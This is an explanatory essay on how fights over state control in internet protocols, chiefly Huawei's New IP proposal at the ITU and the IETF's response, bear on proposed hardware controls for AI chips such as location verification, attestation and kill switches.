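# What fights over state control in internet protocols teach about controls built into AI chips

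## What does it mean to build control into a network or a chip?

A government that wants to keep an advanced computer chip out of another country can ban shipments there and punish anyone who breaks the law. Punishment usually comes after the chip has been shipped, and only if someone finds out. The government can also try to have the chip itself built to help enforce the rule. For example, the manufacturer could design the chip to answer timed messages from servers at known locations, so that the delay in each answer puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. The chip would then provide evidence of its location wherever its owner took it, and if it stopped answering, inspectors would have a reason to investigate.

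The United States has so far relied on the law. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. A 2024 working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, describes how one smuggler got round the restrictions. The smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China, where nothing in the chips prevented their use.

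Attempts to build control into technical design are older than AI chips. In 1993 the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a back door for officials, and in 2019 the Chinese company Huawei and its partners proposed New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic rules. Similar proposals now cover AI accelerators. The most visible is the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025 that would make location checks compulsory.

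### Design as a form of regulation

Legal scholars writing about the internet worked out what is peculiar about such rules in the late 1990s. Reidenberg (1998), in *Lex Informatica*, argued that technical capabilities and design choices impose rules on a network's users, and that policymakers should recognise these rules as a source of regulation alongside statutes. Lawrence Lessig made the idea famous in his book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), which most people know by its slogan, "code is law". In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) defined code as the hardware as well as the software that make cyberspace what it is, so the theory has covered chips from the start.

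In *Code v2*, Lessig (2006) describes four constraints on what a person does: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning how the physical or technical world is built. A government can act through any of them. To reduce the theft of car radios, it could threaten thieves with life in prison. Or manufacturers could lock each radio electronically to one car, so that a stolen radio no longer works. The second method may cost less and is much less barbaric.

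The car radio's lock is similar to some of the controls now offered for AI chips. But the radio's owner wants the lock because it works against thieves, whereas a control on an exported chip may work against the chip's owner.

Rules built into a technology can be harder to see than laws. A statute has a text and a legislature that answers for it. *Regulation by Software* (Grimmelmann, 2005) gives the example of streaming media players, most of which at that time did not let users save what they played. Companies had chosen this deliberately, usually to protect copyright holders, but a user might never have realised that anyone had made a choice. Lessig worried that governments would like this property too much, since it lets them get a result without the political consequences of asking for it openly. But a built-in rule can also be visibly deliberate, and Lessig's own counterexample is the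 speed bump, which drivers know was put there on purpose. A location check that Congress debates in public is closer to the speed bump, because the firms that buy accelerators by the thousand would know about it, though the people who rent computing time from them might not.

A second difference, and probably the more serious one for chips, is the chance to appeal. A court hears a case after the event and can consider circumstances nobody foresaw. Software applies its rules at the moment of the act, as Grimmelmann points out, and only to the facts its programmer thought relevant in advance. Suppose a chip needs a valid licence to run, and a clerical error stops the renewal from arriving. A judge would excuse the owner, but the chip would slow down or stop anyway, and the owner could only complain afterwards to whoever issues the licences.

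Legislatures amend laws in public and usually slowly, whereas a programmer can rewrite a program in an afternoon and its users cannot alter it at all. Nobody can change a chip's circuits after it leaves the factory, but much of its behaviour depends on firmware, the low-level software inside the device, which the manufacturer can update. CNAS favours limits that the exporter could adjust after the sale, so that policy can keep pace with AI. This is sensible for the regulator, but the buyer would be paying for a machine without knowing what rule it will enforce in three years.

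Rules in software also fail differently from laws. A loophole in a statute lets some people escape it, but according to Grimmelmann, a hacker who replaces the regulating program gains the same absolute control that its programmer had.

### Layers and the end-to-end argument

The internet's design made control difficult for a long time. Its protocols, the shared rules by which computers exchange data, are arranged in layers. The Internet Protocol (IP) moves small packets of data from one address to another. Above it, the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) puts the packets back in order and has the sender resend any that went missing. Applications such as email and web browsers sit on top. Each layer uses the one below it without depending on how that layer works internally.

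IP and TCP do not require the network to identify what packets contain or who in real life sent them. In the 2000 magazine essay *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig argued that this design made the internet hard to regulate, but warned that companies and governments could change that by adding layers that identify users and label content.

An engineering argument for keeping the middle of the network simple comes from *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984), which discusses where in a system a function belongs. Its main example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The network may lose or damage packets, but a disk may also return bad data, the software may make a mistake in copying, or either machine may crash. A perfectly reliable network would prevent only the network errors, so the program still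 has to check the finished copy. It does this by computing a checksum (a short number derived from the file's contents) at B and comparing it with the one from A. Once the program makes that check, perfect reliability in the network adds nothing to correctness. A more reliable network may still save time because fewer transfers need repeating, so the paper allows for partial measures in the network.

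"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case of the mistake at M.I.T., where the paper was written. A network there checked each packet on every hop between gateways, the machines that joined the local networks, so programmers assumed their data was safe. But one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data internally, where no check applied. Over time it corrupted an operating system's source files, and the files' owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

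Encryption follows the same pattern. If the network encrypts, users must trust it with their keys, and the data is unencrypted between the network's edge and the application. Encryption at the two ends avoids both problems. But Saltzer and colleagues grant that automatic encryption by the network may be justified to stop a misbehaving user or program from deliberately sending out information that it should not expose. The end-to-end argument concerns functions that serve the people at the ends. It does not show that a control against those people belongs there, where they could remove it. Anyone who wants such a control has a technical reason to put it where the user cannot reach it, whether in the middle of a network or inside a chip.

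### Who decides on a protocol

Most core internet standards come from the Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, which dates from 1986. It has no members, and anyone can join a working group by signing up to its mailing list. Participants are supposed to speak as individuals, even when an employer pays them to be there. More than 7,000 people take part each year. The IETF publishes its work in numbered documents called RFCs, which nobody is obliged to use.

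The IETF has no formal membership, so it cannot sensibly hold votes, because anyone could bring in a crowd. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* quotes the creed that the engineer Dave Clark offered in 1992, which rejected "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code". Running code means that working implementations count for more than plans on paper. Under the IETF's guide to its working groups, rough consensus requires a very large majority of those who care to agree, after the group has heard the minority and dealt with its points. The chairs judge when the group has reached it. They used to gauge agreement by asking the room to hum, but have largely stopped because humming puts remote participants at a disadvantage.

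Nottingham and Resnick (2026) try to define the practice in *Making Decisions in the IETF*, a July 2026 draft that is still a work in progress. They write that an objection is judged on its merits, whatever the title of the person who makes it. One sound objection that the group has failed to answer can hold up a proposal, but many objections that nobody can explain need not. Participants can appeal the chairs' rulings.

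The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), by contrast, is a United Nations agency whose members are states, each with one vote. Companies can pay to join its standards arm, ITU-T, and their engineers do much of the drafting, but governments hold the formal power. Delegates mostly try to agree without a vote. ITU-T calls its standards "recommendations", and they become binding only when a government writes them into national law or a contract requires them.

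A state that wants a control in a protocol can bargain with other states at the ITU. But at the IETF it has to send engineers who can answer other engineers' objections, and then hope that companies implement the result.

### AI accelerators, export rules and chip keys

A few companies and the governments that can give them orders, rather than either body, decide what goes into an AI accelerator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names Nvidia for design, the Taiwanese company TSMC for manufacture, and ASML among the suppliers of the machines that make chips. The paper presents this concentration as a reason to govern AI through hardware. Chips are also physical objects that only one party can hold at a time, unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. Developers need a great many of them, as the computing power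 used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade. A rule about high-end data-centre AI chips would affect few other chips, since they made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

US export controls rest on the same reasoning. They are meant to limit adversaries' military and surveillance uses of AI, and they require a licence for shipments of chips above certain performance levels. In October 2023 the government extended them to some consumer graphics processors and to dozens more countries that it suspected of passing chips on to China. CNAS finds two weaknesses in the controls. The first is that exporters check buyers against the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of banned organisations, but a smuggler can set up a new shell company in days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to get it listed.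 The second is that officials cannot see who holds a chip after export or what it is being used for, so they restrict harmless buyers along with the rest. In its 2023 rules, the department invited proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from some of the restrictions.

Any scheme of this kind needs a way to verify that an answer comes from a particular chip and not from an imitation. This is usually done with a pair of mathematically linked keys. The manufacturer places a secret key inside the chip, ideally where no software can read it, and vouches for the matching public key. To check the chip, a server sends it a new random number each time, so that no one can pass the check by replaying an old answer. The chip signs the number and returns the signature, which can only be produced with the secret key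 but which anyone can verify with the public key. The chip can also sign a digital fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded, so the server can check whether someone has altered the firmware.

A signed statement of this sort about a chip's identity or state is called an attestation. The technique is already in commercial use. Google, for instance, uses it to check remotely that chips in its data centres have not been compromised, but those are its own machines in its own buildings. An attestation shows only that whoever answered holds the key, so a person who extracted the key could answer from a laptop anywhere. CNAS concedes that commercial mechanisms are not typically designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, and a smuggler working for a state may have both the funding and the access.

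### Four things a control can do

O'Gara and colleagues separate mechanisms that give outsiders visibility from those that enforce a rule. A comparison with the internet requires dividing visibility further, because many of the fiercest fights there were over the power to read people's messages. A chip that helps to show which country it is in does not give anyone that power. It therefore helps to ask whether a control can identify, report, give access to content, or disable.

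| What the control does | Example in a network | Example in an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| **Identify:** establish which device or person is present | A login or digital certificate | Attestation with the chip's secret key |
| **Report:** pass on a fact about the device or its use | A record of who connected to whom, and when | Location verification; usage reports |
| **Give access to content:** let an outsider read the data itself | Lawful interception; key escrow | A back door to a model or its training data |
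| **Disable:** stop or limit the device | Cutting off a user's connection | Offline licensing; a kill switch |

Location verification belongs under reporting. The version CNAS describes gives a chip's maximum distance from a server, which is enough to show that the chip is not in China but too coarse to give an address. Usage reports also belong there, though less clearly. A count of the operations a chip has performed reveals little, but a report on what data went into a training run comes much closer to revealing content, so O'Gara and colleagues look for ways to verify claims about training data without exposing the data or the model.

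Offline licensing is a way to disable a chip. The chip uses up its licence as it computes, and slows down or turns off if the licence runs out before somebody renews it. A kill switch has the same effect, but only when somebody activates it. Limits on how many chips can work together at high speed also count as disabling, because they prevent one use, training the largest models, and leave the others.

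These categories describe what a control does at a given time, and a control can move from one to another. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing location reports with a function that deactivates chips in forbidden countries. Whether a manufacturer could add that function to chips it has already sold depends largely on what the chips' firmware can control and who holds the key used to sign firmware updates.

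## What did the New IP proposal contain, and would it have increased state control?

In September 2019 three Chinese companies and a Chinese ministry asked the ITU to begin work on New IP, a successor to the Internet Protocol. Six months later the *Financial Times* reported that New IP would build authoritarian control into the internet's foundations. People have disagreed since about whether it was an engineering project or a means of political control. The documents resolve part of this disagreement, but they omit much of what an engineer would need to build the protocol.

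### The proposal and its sponsors

The main text of the proposal is ITU contribution C83. Its entry in the ITU document register, *New IP, Shaping Future Network* (2019), is dated 10 September 2019 and lists four sponsors: China Mobile, China Unicom, Huawei, and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

The register lists the ministry and China Mobile as sponsors of C83, but not China Telecom. That settles the question, though other accounts differ. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, names CAICT, a research institute under the ministry, instead of the ministry itself. The *Financial Times*, according to the summary in Input's *China wants to develop authoritarian friendly internet protocol*, included China Telecom and left out China Mobile. The newspaper may have merged C83 with a follow-up from February 2020 that China Telecom did co-sponsor,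 which the register lists as ITU's *New IP potential standards in 2021* (2020). The ministry's sponsorship matters because it makes C83 a proposal from the Chinese state as well as from companies with a commercial interest.

Sharp's *An analysis of the "New IP" proposal to the ITU-T*, a discussion paper for the Internet Society, quotes the sponsors as wanting research towards a "top-down design for the future network" during the ITU's next study period. Huawei explained the idea at the same meeting in slides numbered TD598, listed in the register as ITU's *Tutorial on C83* (2019). On 27 September, the ITU's advisory group on standards sent the proposal and the slides to all of its study groups, the committees that do the technical work, with a request for comments, ITU's *LS/o on New IP, Shaping Future Network* (2019).

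The ITU keeps working documents such as C83 behind a members' login, so most people who argued about New IP in 2020 could not read them. In *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?*, a University of Pennsylvania Carey Law School paper, Mueller and Yoo (2023) examined the internal documents and Huawei's research papers and found high-level plans for future protocols but nothing that anyone could adopt as a standard. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses, also found no complete public description. Any claim about what New IP would have done is therefore partly a guess about how the ITU would have filled in the details.

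### Networks and addresses

Satellite systems, factory machinery and small sensors increasingly use their own communication protocols. C83 warned that the network could break up into "islands" with complicated translators between them. Huawei called these varied networks "ManyNets" and proposed a common protocol to join them. ICANN's technologists predicted that the proposal would instead replace the single internet with a patchwork of networks loosely connected through gateways. Any gateway is a possible control point, since whoever runs it can decide what passes. Proponents told an ITU meeting in June 2020 that ManyNets was a trend they wanted to accommodate, not their goal.

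But IP already joins unlike networks. Sharp points to a 1977 demonstration that linked a radio network, a satellite network and the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor. Today's internet joins more than 60,000 separately run networks. States can already control the places where those networks cross a border. According to ChinaFile's *The Future of the Locknet*, China has kept its exchange points with the outside world fairly few, and it controls, directly or indirectly, the equipment that carries traffic inside the country. ManyNets would not change that power.

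The proposed addresses were a bigger change. An IP address today marks the point where a device attaches to the network, and it has a fixed length, which is 128 bits in the newer version, IPv6. Huawei argued that such long addresses burden cheap, low-power sensors, and that addresses tied to fixed locations work poorly for satellites. It wanted addresses of variable length, whose first few bits would indicate how a router should interpret the rest. An address might give a geographic position or name a piece of content, and routers would send a request for content towards the nearest copy. Sharp's list of possible address types also includes IDs for devices and for people.

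A router that forwards requests by the name of the content must read that name, so its operator could refuse to forward a request. If an address named a person, the operator of every router on the path could record who was communicating. Mueller and Yoo reply that Huawei proposed only a flexible format, and that somebody would still have to design each type of address. They add that addressing by content need not identify people. In Named Data Networking, an American research design, a request carries no information about who sent it. This addresses tracking better than censorship, because a request must still include the name of the content.

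Neither kind of address would by itself reveal the contents of an encrypted packet. Huawei left open whether the new addresses would replace IPv6 or serve only special networks. If they replaced it, an organization would have to assign them worldwide, and that organization might hold more power than any router operator.

### Guaranteed delay and instructions in packets

Routers today forward packets on a "best effort" basis. Packets wait in a queue at each router, and if the queue grows too long, the router drops some of them. Email works despite these delays and losses, and video call software is designed to handle them. Huawei argued that remote surgery and factory machines controlled over a network need a guaranteed maximum delay.

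The IETF had already tried twice to improve on best effort. Its Integrated Services design of 1994 let an application reserve capacity on every router along a path, but the routers had to keep track of every reservation, which is a heavy load in a large network. Differentiated Services, from 1998, sorts packets into priority classes, which is simpler but provides no guarantees.

New IP would put a "contract" in each packet, between the header and the data it carries. Its clauses would tell each router how to treat the packet, for instance by specifying how much delay is acceptable. Huawei also wanted users to be able to specify a custom function for the network to perform on the packet, according to CnTechPost's *Huawei aims to reshape Internet with protocol called New IP* (2020). ICANN compares this to "active networks", an idea from the 1990s in which packets carried code for routers to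 run.

This appears to give users more say over the network, but routers would have to read the contracts, so their operators would learn something about what each packet was for and could decide whether to honour its terms. Durand (2021) takes the argument much further in *New IP*, a slide presentation by an ICANN technologist. Reserved capacity is expensive, so somebody would have to pay for it. From this, Durand infers that the network would have to charge individual users, that every router would therefore have to authenticate every packet, and that "population control" would become a key feature of the internet's architecture. These conclusions do not follow, because networks could bill one another for totals and leave each sender's own provider to charge the sender, much as telephone companies have done with international calls.

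Operators can already favour some traffic within their own networks, and some internet providers do this with Differentiated Services. A guarantee across several networks would still require their owners to agree on terms and prices. Sharp gives this as an important reason why the earlier schemes never spread across the internet. The Internet Society points out that light travels only 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so no contract in a packet could produce the near-instant worldwide response that some of Huawei's examples required.

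### Intrinsic security, and one packet through both designs

Most of the controversy concerns what Huawei called "intrinsic security", which addresses a real weakness. A sender can put a false source address on a packet, and attackers use this to hide while they flood a target with traffic from many machines at once in a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. The 2019 tutorial did little more than list aims, including accountability, privacy and protection against such attacks. Huawei outlined a mechanism in a further contribution to the ITU in March 2020, which Mueller and Yoo describe in some detail.

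The table compares how today's IP and the design Huawei outlined would handle a packet that a person in one country sends through a transit network to a server in another.

| Where the packet is | Today's IP | New IP |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's device | Writes the sender's and recipient's addresses in the header | May use a new type of address, and adds a contract that asks for a certain delay or treatment |
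| Sender's provider | Can check that the source address is genuine, but does not always do so | Checks the source address and an encrypted value tied to the subscriber's real identity, then adds an authentication code |
| Transit network | Reads the destination address and forwards the packet when its turn comes | Also reads the type of address and the contract, and sets aside capacity or priority |
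| Recipient's network | Delivers the packet, or blocks it by its address, without proof that the source is genuine | Checks the authentication code, discards packets that fail, and can ask the sender's network to cut the sender off |

Routers in the transit network could not identify a packet's sender unless the address itself did. Only the sender's provider would hold the key to the encrypted value, which would change with each flow of packets so that outsiders could not link one person's activities together.

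The sender's provider would have gained more. Today it can usually work out which subscriber was using an address, but that proves little if somebody forged the address. Under New IP, it would have checked a packet against a subscriber's identity before letting it out, so a government with power over the provider could have traced traffic to a subscriber more reliably. But the trace would often have led to another victim because, as Mueller and Yoo note, many attackers work through other people's hijacked computers.

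Huawei's design would let the recipient's network act against senders outside its own territory. A network can already discard traffic from an address, but the sender can still reach everyone else. With this design, it could also ask an "accountability agent" in the sender's network to stop the sender at the source. Huawei offered this as a defence against DDoS attacks, and it could well help with them. Mueller and Yoo accept that someone could use the same request to censor a speaker in another country.

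They also found that the documents do not specify whether the sender's operator would judge each request or software would grant it automatically. An operator might refuse a foreign censor's request, but automatic approval could let a government silence people who live outside its jurisdiction.

Intrinsic security would perform functions that engineers have also proposed for chips, namely identifying, reporting and disabling. The mechanism, as Mueller and Yoo describe it, would not give an operator access to the contents of encrypted packets. A state could also pursue these controls without New IP, because they hardly need a new protocol. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing had developed a similar system for checking source addresses more than a decade earlier, and a version of it ran on a Chinese IPv6 network. In 2021 Huawei researchers published nearly the same security design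 again, this time for IPv6.

### The dispute

The *Financial Times* published two articles on New IP in March 2020. Kaufmann's *Quand Internet sera chinois* (2020) reproduces part of the longer one in French. The reporters had seen a standards proposal and slides from closed ITU meetings. They noted that Huawei had explained little about how the network would work, but still wrote that the Chinese project could build centralised control into the network's architecture. Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard professor who writes about surveillance, told them she found the prospect terrifying.

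Other outlets repeated one detail, a "shut up command". Engadget's *China, Huawei propose internet protocol with a built-in killswitch* (2020) described it as a way for a central part of the network to cut off data going to or from an address.

Within days, the Internet Governance Project, a group of academics who study internet policy, published a rebuttal. *About that Chinese reinvention of the Internet* (2020) called a command to block addresses "laughably infeasible" because the world's governments and businesses would never agree on who should control it. Network operators could already block any address they liked. The rebuttal also described the leaked material as a two-year-old public document. That was wrong about C83, which the ITU register lists as a restricted document from September 2019.

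Judging by the internal documents, both accounts were partly wrong. A shut-off function did exist on paper, and Mueller and Yoo identify the accountability agent as the source of the reported command. But one network would send its request directly to another, with no central point of control. This weakens both the newspaper's claim of central control and the argument that the function could never work.

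OCTO-017, ICANN's October 2020 analysis, identified a strong tie between addresses and users in New IP and warned that it "could make pervasive monitoring much easier". According to the analysis, any router on the path would have full access to information about which user was doing what, and content providers would know the identity of everyone who connected to them.

This does not fit Huawei's March 2020 contribution, which encrypts the identifier so that routers outside the sender's network cannot read it. The two sides probably disagree because they used different documents. ICANN relied on public material, namely Huawei's blogs, a draft sent to the IETF, slides from a conference talk and an ITU letter, while Mueller and Yoo had the restricted contribution. ICANN's concern still has a basis in Huawei's own words. The Internet Governance Project's *ICANN OCTO report on New IP* (2020) quotes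 the company's view that the network should apply security policies "based on user identity", which is difficult if the network cannot tell who the user is. And if the ITU had gone on to define addresses that name people, encrypting a separate identifier would not have protected anyone.

Other critics claimed much more than the documents supported. Slashdot's *China and Huawei's Dystopian 'New IP' Plan for 6G* quotes an analysis from the website Just Security, which claims that individuals "must register to use the internet" and that authorities can shut off anyone's access at any time. Huawei did propose an identifier linked to a subscriber, and a way for one network to send another a request to cut somebody off. But only a country's own law could require people to register or let officials order a disconnection. China already requires real-name registration under today's protocols.

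Xu Zhijun, then Huawei's rotating chairman, told reporters that New IP was "a purely technical subject" and still only a research topic (CnTechPost, *Huawei rotating chairman*). That is hard to reconcile with C83, whose full title proposes a discussion of "strategy transformation for ITU-T". Moving the design of the internet's core protocol to the ITU-T, where governments hold the votes, is a political proposal, whatever the protocol's technical design. Hogewoning, writing for the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe, also thought the technology was less dangerous than the beliefs behind it, which departed from openness and end-user control.

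Mueller and Yoo doubt that control was New IP's only purpose and find an economic motive equally plausible, though they do not argue that the proposal was harmless. China already censors and monitors its internet effectively by licensing providers, owning the main connections and holding companies responsible for what their users post. Most of New IP's features match the industrial networks that China's economic planners want, and Huawei stood to profit from them. By July 2020, Huawei was presenting the protocols as an addition for industries such as manufacturing and energy, and no longer as a replacement for IP. Mueller and Yoo take this as another hint that industry was the real aim, though they grant that a cynic would call it a retreat from bad publicity.

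They also think the ITU would have been a poor way to spread state control abroad. One objecting state can normally block a technical standard there, and several objected to New IP in December 2020. Even an approved standard needs companies to adopt it. The ITU had backed two earlier sets of networking protocols, X.25 in the 1970s and OSI in the 1980s, and both lost to TCP/IP. New IP would have been harder to introduce than these because, ICANN found, it could not work with existing equipment and would have to run beside today's internet, probably for decades.

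The security features do not fit the economic explanation well. According to their paper, these features are missing from several of Huawei's presentations outside the ITU and, unlike many of the other features, do not come from a large body of published research. This could suggest that Huawei added them to appeal to governments. But governments also have good reason to want protection from DDoS attacks, so that appeal would be weak evidence that the features were meant to increase state control.

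The case against the control motive is also mostly about what China needs at home, while Washington's fear is about other countries. In a September 2025 letter to Futurewei, Huawei's American research arm, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) still linked New IP to the export of Beijing's model of internet control. A government that has not spent decades building such a system might well welcome one that came with its network equipment. But in Huawei's design both the tracing and the shut-off depend on the sender's provider, so a government that cannot already give orders to its providers would gain little from the protocol. A government that can would get better evidence of which subscriber sent what and, if providers granted shut-off requests automatically, some ability to have traffic shut off in other countries' networks.

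## How did the IETF and others answer New IP, and what became of it?

The ITU also asked the IETF, which maintains the Internet Protocol, to comment on New IP. The IETF answered on 30 March 2020 with a liaison statement, a formal letter between standards bodies. The letter came out in the same month as the *Financial Times* articles about authoritarian control, but it does not mention surveillance, censorship or China. It mentions privacy once, in a list of things that good designs take into account.

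### The IETF's letter

The IETF's *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"* (2020) found no evidence that anyone needed a "monolithic 'New IP' designed from the top down". It also corrected some of the proposal's factual claims. The proposal had said that the existing network was designed for only telephones and computers, and the IETF replied that sensors and other small connected devices already numbered in the billions and that its working group for them was ten years old. Huawei and its partners had also presented satellite links as a new challenge, although the IETF had published a document on running TCP over satellites in 1999.

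On delay, the letter lists about ten IETF projects since the 1990s and notes that video conferencing, augmented reality and online games already run over the internet. This argument is weaker than the point about satellites, because it shows that engineers were working on the problem but not that they had solved it. Several of the projects were unfinished, and Sharp acknowledges that work on guaranteed delay has mostly concerned networks under a single administration. ETNO, the association of Europe's telecoms operators, also opposed New IP but accepted that current networks could hardly meet some requirements of virtual and augmented reality.

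The IETF also thought two of Huawei's aims for addresses conflicted. Huawei wanted different kinds of address to work together, but without complicated translators between networks. Suppose a sensor has a short numerical address and a film has an address based on its name. A router that handles only one kind cannot find the other, so a machine at the boundary has to keep a record of which address stands for which and rewrite the packets. That machine adds delay and another point of failure. IP avoids the problem by giving all networks one shared address system.

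Routers built for New IP might have worked without translators, because each address would have indicated its own format. But the billions of devices already using IP would still have needed them.

The IETF also asserted its authority over the protocol. It holds the copyright in the IP specifications and what it calls "change control", so it asked the ITU not to accept proposals to extend IP until the IETF had discussed them. It promised to treat proposals to extend ITU technologies the same way. The request covered changes to IP but not a separate protocol meant to replace it, and the letter says the documents did not make clear which Huawei intended. Some at the ITU resented the request. The ITU's *Report of the sixth TSAG meeting (virtual, 21-25 September 2020)* (2020) records that the question of whether the ITU needed other bodies' permission to start new work came up in discussion,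 but does not name who asked it.

The IETF argued that replacing the existing protocols outright with a top-down design would "create network islands" and damage the connections between networks. In its letter, it contrasted this approach with its development of QUIC, a newer protocol that speeds up web traffic. Engineers wrote dozens of QUIC implementations while they were still drafting the standard, tested them across the internet, and changed the design in response. Nobody could test a design for the networks of 2030 this way, because those networks did not exist.

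### Why the letter left out state control

The IETF probably avoided accusing the sponsors of wanting to control people partly because of its audience. The ITU's members include China and many other governments that monitor their citizens' communications. The sponsors could also have denied such an accusation, whereas they could not deny that incompatible addresses need translating. The documents the IETF had received gave it little basis for the accusation either, since the 2019 tutorial listed security aims without describing a mechanism.

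The RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe, made different arguments to the ITU and to the public. Its *Response to "New IP, Shaping Future Network" proposal* (2020), filed with the ITU in February, called the technical reasoning flawed and objected to the move away from "bottom-up" decisions, but did not mention surveillance or blocking. In April, Hogewoning's *Do We Need a New IP?*, an article on the RIPE NCC's website, said that central authorities would control access to the network and could have a particular flow of data blocked. It asked readers to lobby their governments.

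The press coverage came between these two documents, so the change might reflect the news as much as the audience. But in December, when everyone at the ITU knew about the political charges, European states and industry groups still used engineering language there. Their joint paper, *New IP, Future Vertical Communication Networks or similar proposals* (2020), objected that "centralised management" would create single points of failure and make the network easier to damage or attack.

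The weakness of this argument is that none of the letter's objections would apply to a proposal that met a proven need, worked with existing equipment and came through the IETF, even if it made people easier to trace. The version of the security design that Huawei's researchers published for IPv6 in 2021 already avoids some of the objections because it does not replace IP.

### What operators would have had to do

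Sharp, writing for the Internet Society, put more weight on deployment. Operators offered a large design have usually adopted only the useful parts. The first IPv6 specification included IPsec, a system for encrypting and authenticating packets, but it never came into wide use, especially among consumers. Likewise, not every operator uses the source-address checks its equipment offers.

New IP would have required tens of billions of devices to work with a new system while the move from IPv4 to IPv6 was still unfinished. Thousands of network operators would also have needed new business agreements. A government could order its own country's networks to adopt the protocol, but Sharp points out that this would not make them work with networks elsewhere.

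ETNO filed its position with the ITU in November 2020. Its members feared having to replace equipment before they had recovered what they paid for it. They also wanted IP to stay with the IETF, and thought the internet's decentralised structure would help it meet future needs. The IETF and the RIPE NCC could have lost influence if the ITU had taken over the design of IP, so one might suspect that they opposed New IP to keep that influence. There is less reason to suspect this of the operators, whose main stake was in their own networks.

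The Internet Governance Project, an academic group that had dismissed fears of a Chinese takeover, thought Huawei had a fair complaint about the established standards bodies. Mobile telephony has moved through distinct generations, from 3G to 5G, while internet standards change only in small steps. The group said this gradual approach keeps the internet stable but leaves no good route for a radical improvement. It warned that such an improvement might one day come from outside and displace the existing system.

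### The refusal at the ITU

In July 2020 Huawei renamed its proposals "Future Vertical Communication Networks". "Vertical" refers to networks that each serve one industry, such as manufacturing. The Internet Society judged that the substance had not changed. By then the proposals had reached two ITU study groups, Study Group 11 on protocols and Study Group 13 on future networks. Each group had two draft "Questions" before it. A Question is a mandate to study a topic, and standards work normally follows.

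In early July 2020, twenty European states, the RIPE NCC and the mobile operators' association GSMA filed a joint paper, *Next steps for proposed work on 'New IP'* (ITU, 2020). Study Group 13 later postponed its decision to December. The proposal had been renamed, but a report to the advisory group, ITU (2020), still identified the new network architecture as "formerly named 'NewIP'".

Governments took sides more openly at the advisory group's meeting in September. Germany presented a paper in which 23 European states, the European Commission, the RIPE NCC and GSMA argued that the ITU should not begin such work without a detailed analysis of what current networks could not do, and that the IETF should lead on internet architecture. The United States, Canada and Japan supported the paper. Russia complained that opponents were trying to stop research within the ITU's mandate. Huawei, China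 Telecom and China Mobile asked for the discussions to continue. Saudi Arabia did not take a clear side, but said that the standards bodies should work together on gaps in the protocols and that the collaboration had to be mutual. According to the minutes, "consensus was elusive at this point".

Both study groups took up the matter again on 18 December. The ITU's (2020) list of papers filed with Study Group 11 includes one in support from ten African states, among them Nigeria, Tanzania and Zambia. The joint European paper had warned that a new architecture would place an unrealistic economic burden on developing countries, so these ten evidently weighed the matter differently. The list gives only their paper's title, not their reasons.

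Huawei and two Chinese operators filed a paper on the "fundamental differences" between the renamed work and New IP. Someone had also proposed a note in each Question saying that the work would not interfere with IP. The Europeans replied that the Questions still concerned addressing, routing and transport, the functions that IP and TCP perform.

Opponents accepted some networks that work without IP. In March 2021 a group at ETSI, a European standards institute, published reports on non-IP networking for uses such as manufacturing. *Internet Evolution Approaches at ITU-T*, a slide presentation by Badran (2022) for the Internet Society, treats such a network as a normal specialised network that needs an IP header only where it connects to the internet. If Huawei had wanted only factory networks, it could probably have pursued them without asking the ITU to study the core functions of IP.

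Study Group 11 met online with 116 delegates from 34 countries. The ITU's *Executive Summary of the SG11 meeting (virtual, 18 December 2020)* (2020) records that they could not agree on the text of the two Questions, on creating them, on asking all member states to approve them, or on discussing them further before the next standards assembly. The meeting also did not support the chairman's suggestion to ask IETF working groups whether they wanted a joint brainstorming session. According to the Internet Society, Study Group 13 also turned down New IP in December 2020.

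The ITU's practice is to decide by consensus, so the objections were enough to stop the Questions without a vote. This counts against the view that moving a protocol to the ITU would hand it to authoritarian governments, because the ITU's own procedure protected the existing internet. But that protection depended on determined opponents turning up, and Huawei's supporters could try again.

### What came after

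They, or others with similar ideas, tried again. *Standards*, a 2022 report by the DNS Research Federation (DNSRF), a non-profit that studies internet policy, describes the original proposals as rebranded, broken into smaller parts and spread across several standards bodies. The table lists the main ITU proposals that Badran connects with New IP.

| Date | Where | Proposal | What it shared with New IP |
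|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Study Group 13 | "Polymorphic networking" for future mobile networks | Several kinds of address and routing in one network |
| March 2021 | Study Group 13 | "Immersive real-time communications" | Holographic calls as a reason for better networks |
| September 2021 | Study Group 17 (security) | Security guidelines for networks with guaranteed delay | Guaranteed delay |
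| March 2022 | World standards assembly | A reference to "intrinsic security" in the resolution on cybersecurity | The name of Huawei's security features |
| June 2022 | World development conference | Training in "IPv6+" | New network functions, but added to IPv6 |
| October 2022 | Study Group 5 (environment) | Fewer network layers, to make networks more sustainable | A redesign of network architecture |

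The resemblance to New IP is sometimes weak. The study of immersive communications is about what holographic calls would need from a network, not about a new protocol. Polymorphic networking resembles New IP in its addresses, but in a research paper that Badran reproduces, "intrinsic security" means something quite different from Huawei's identity checks. The network would keep changing its own structure and operating environment so that an attacker could not rely on a weakness. Counting every use of a phrase as a revival of New IP therefore exaggerates how much of the proposal survived.

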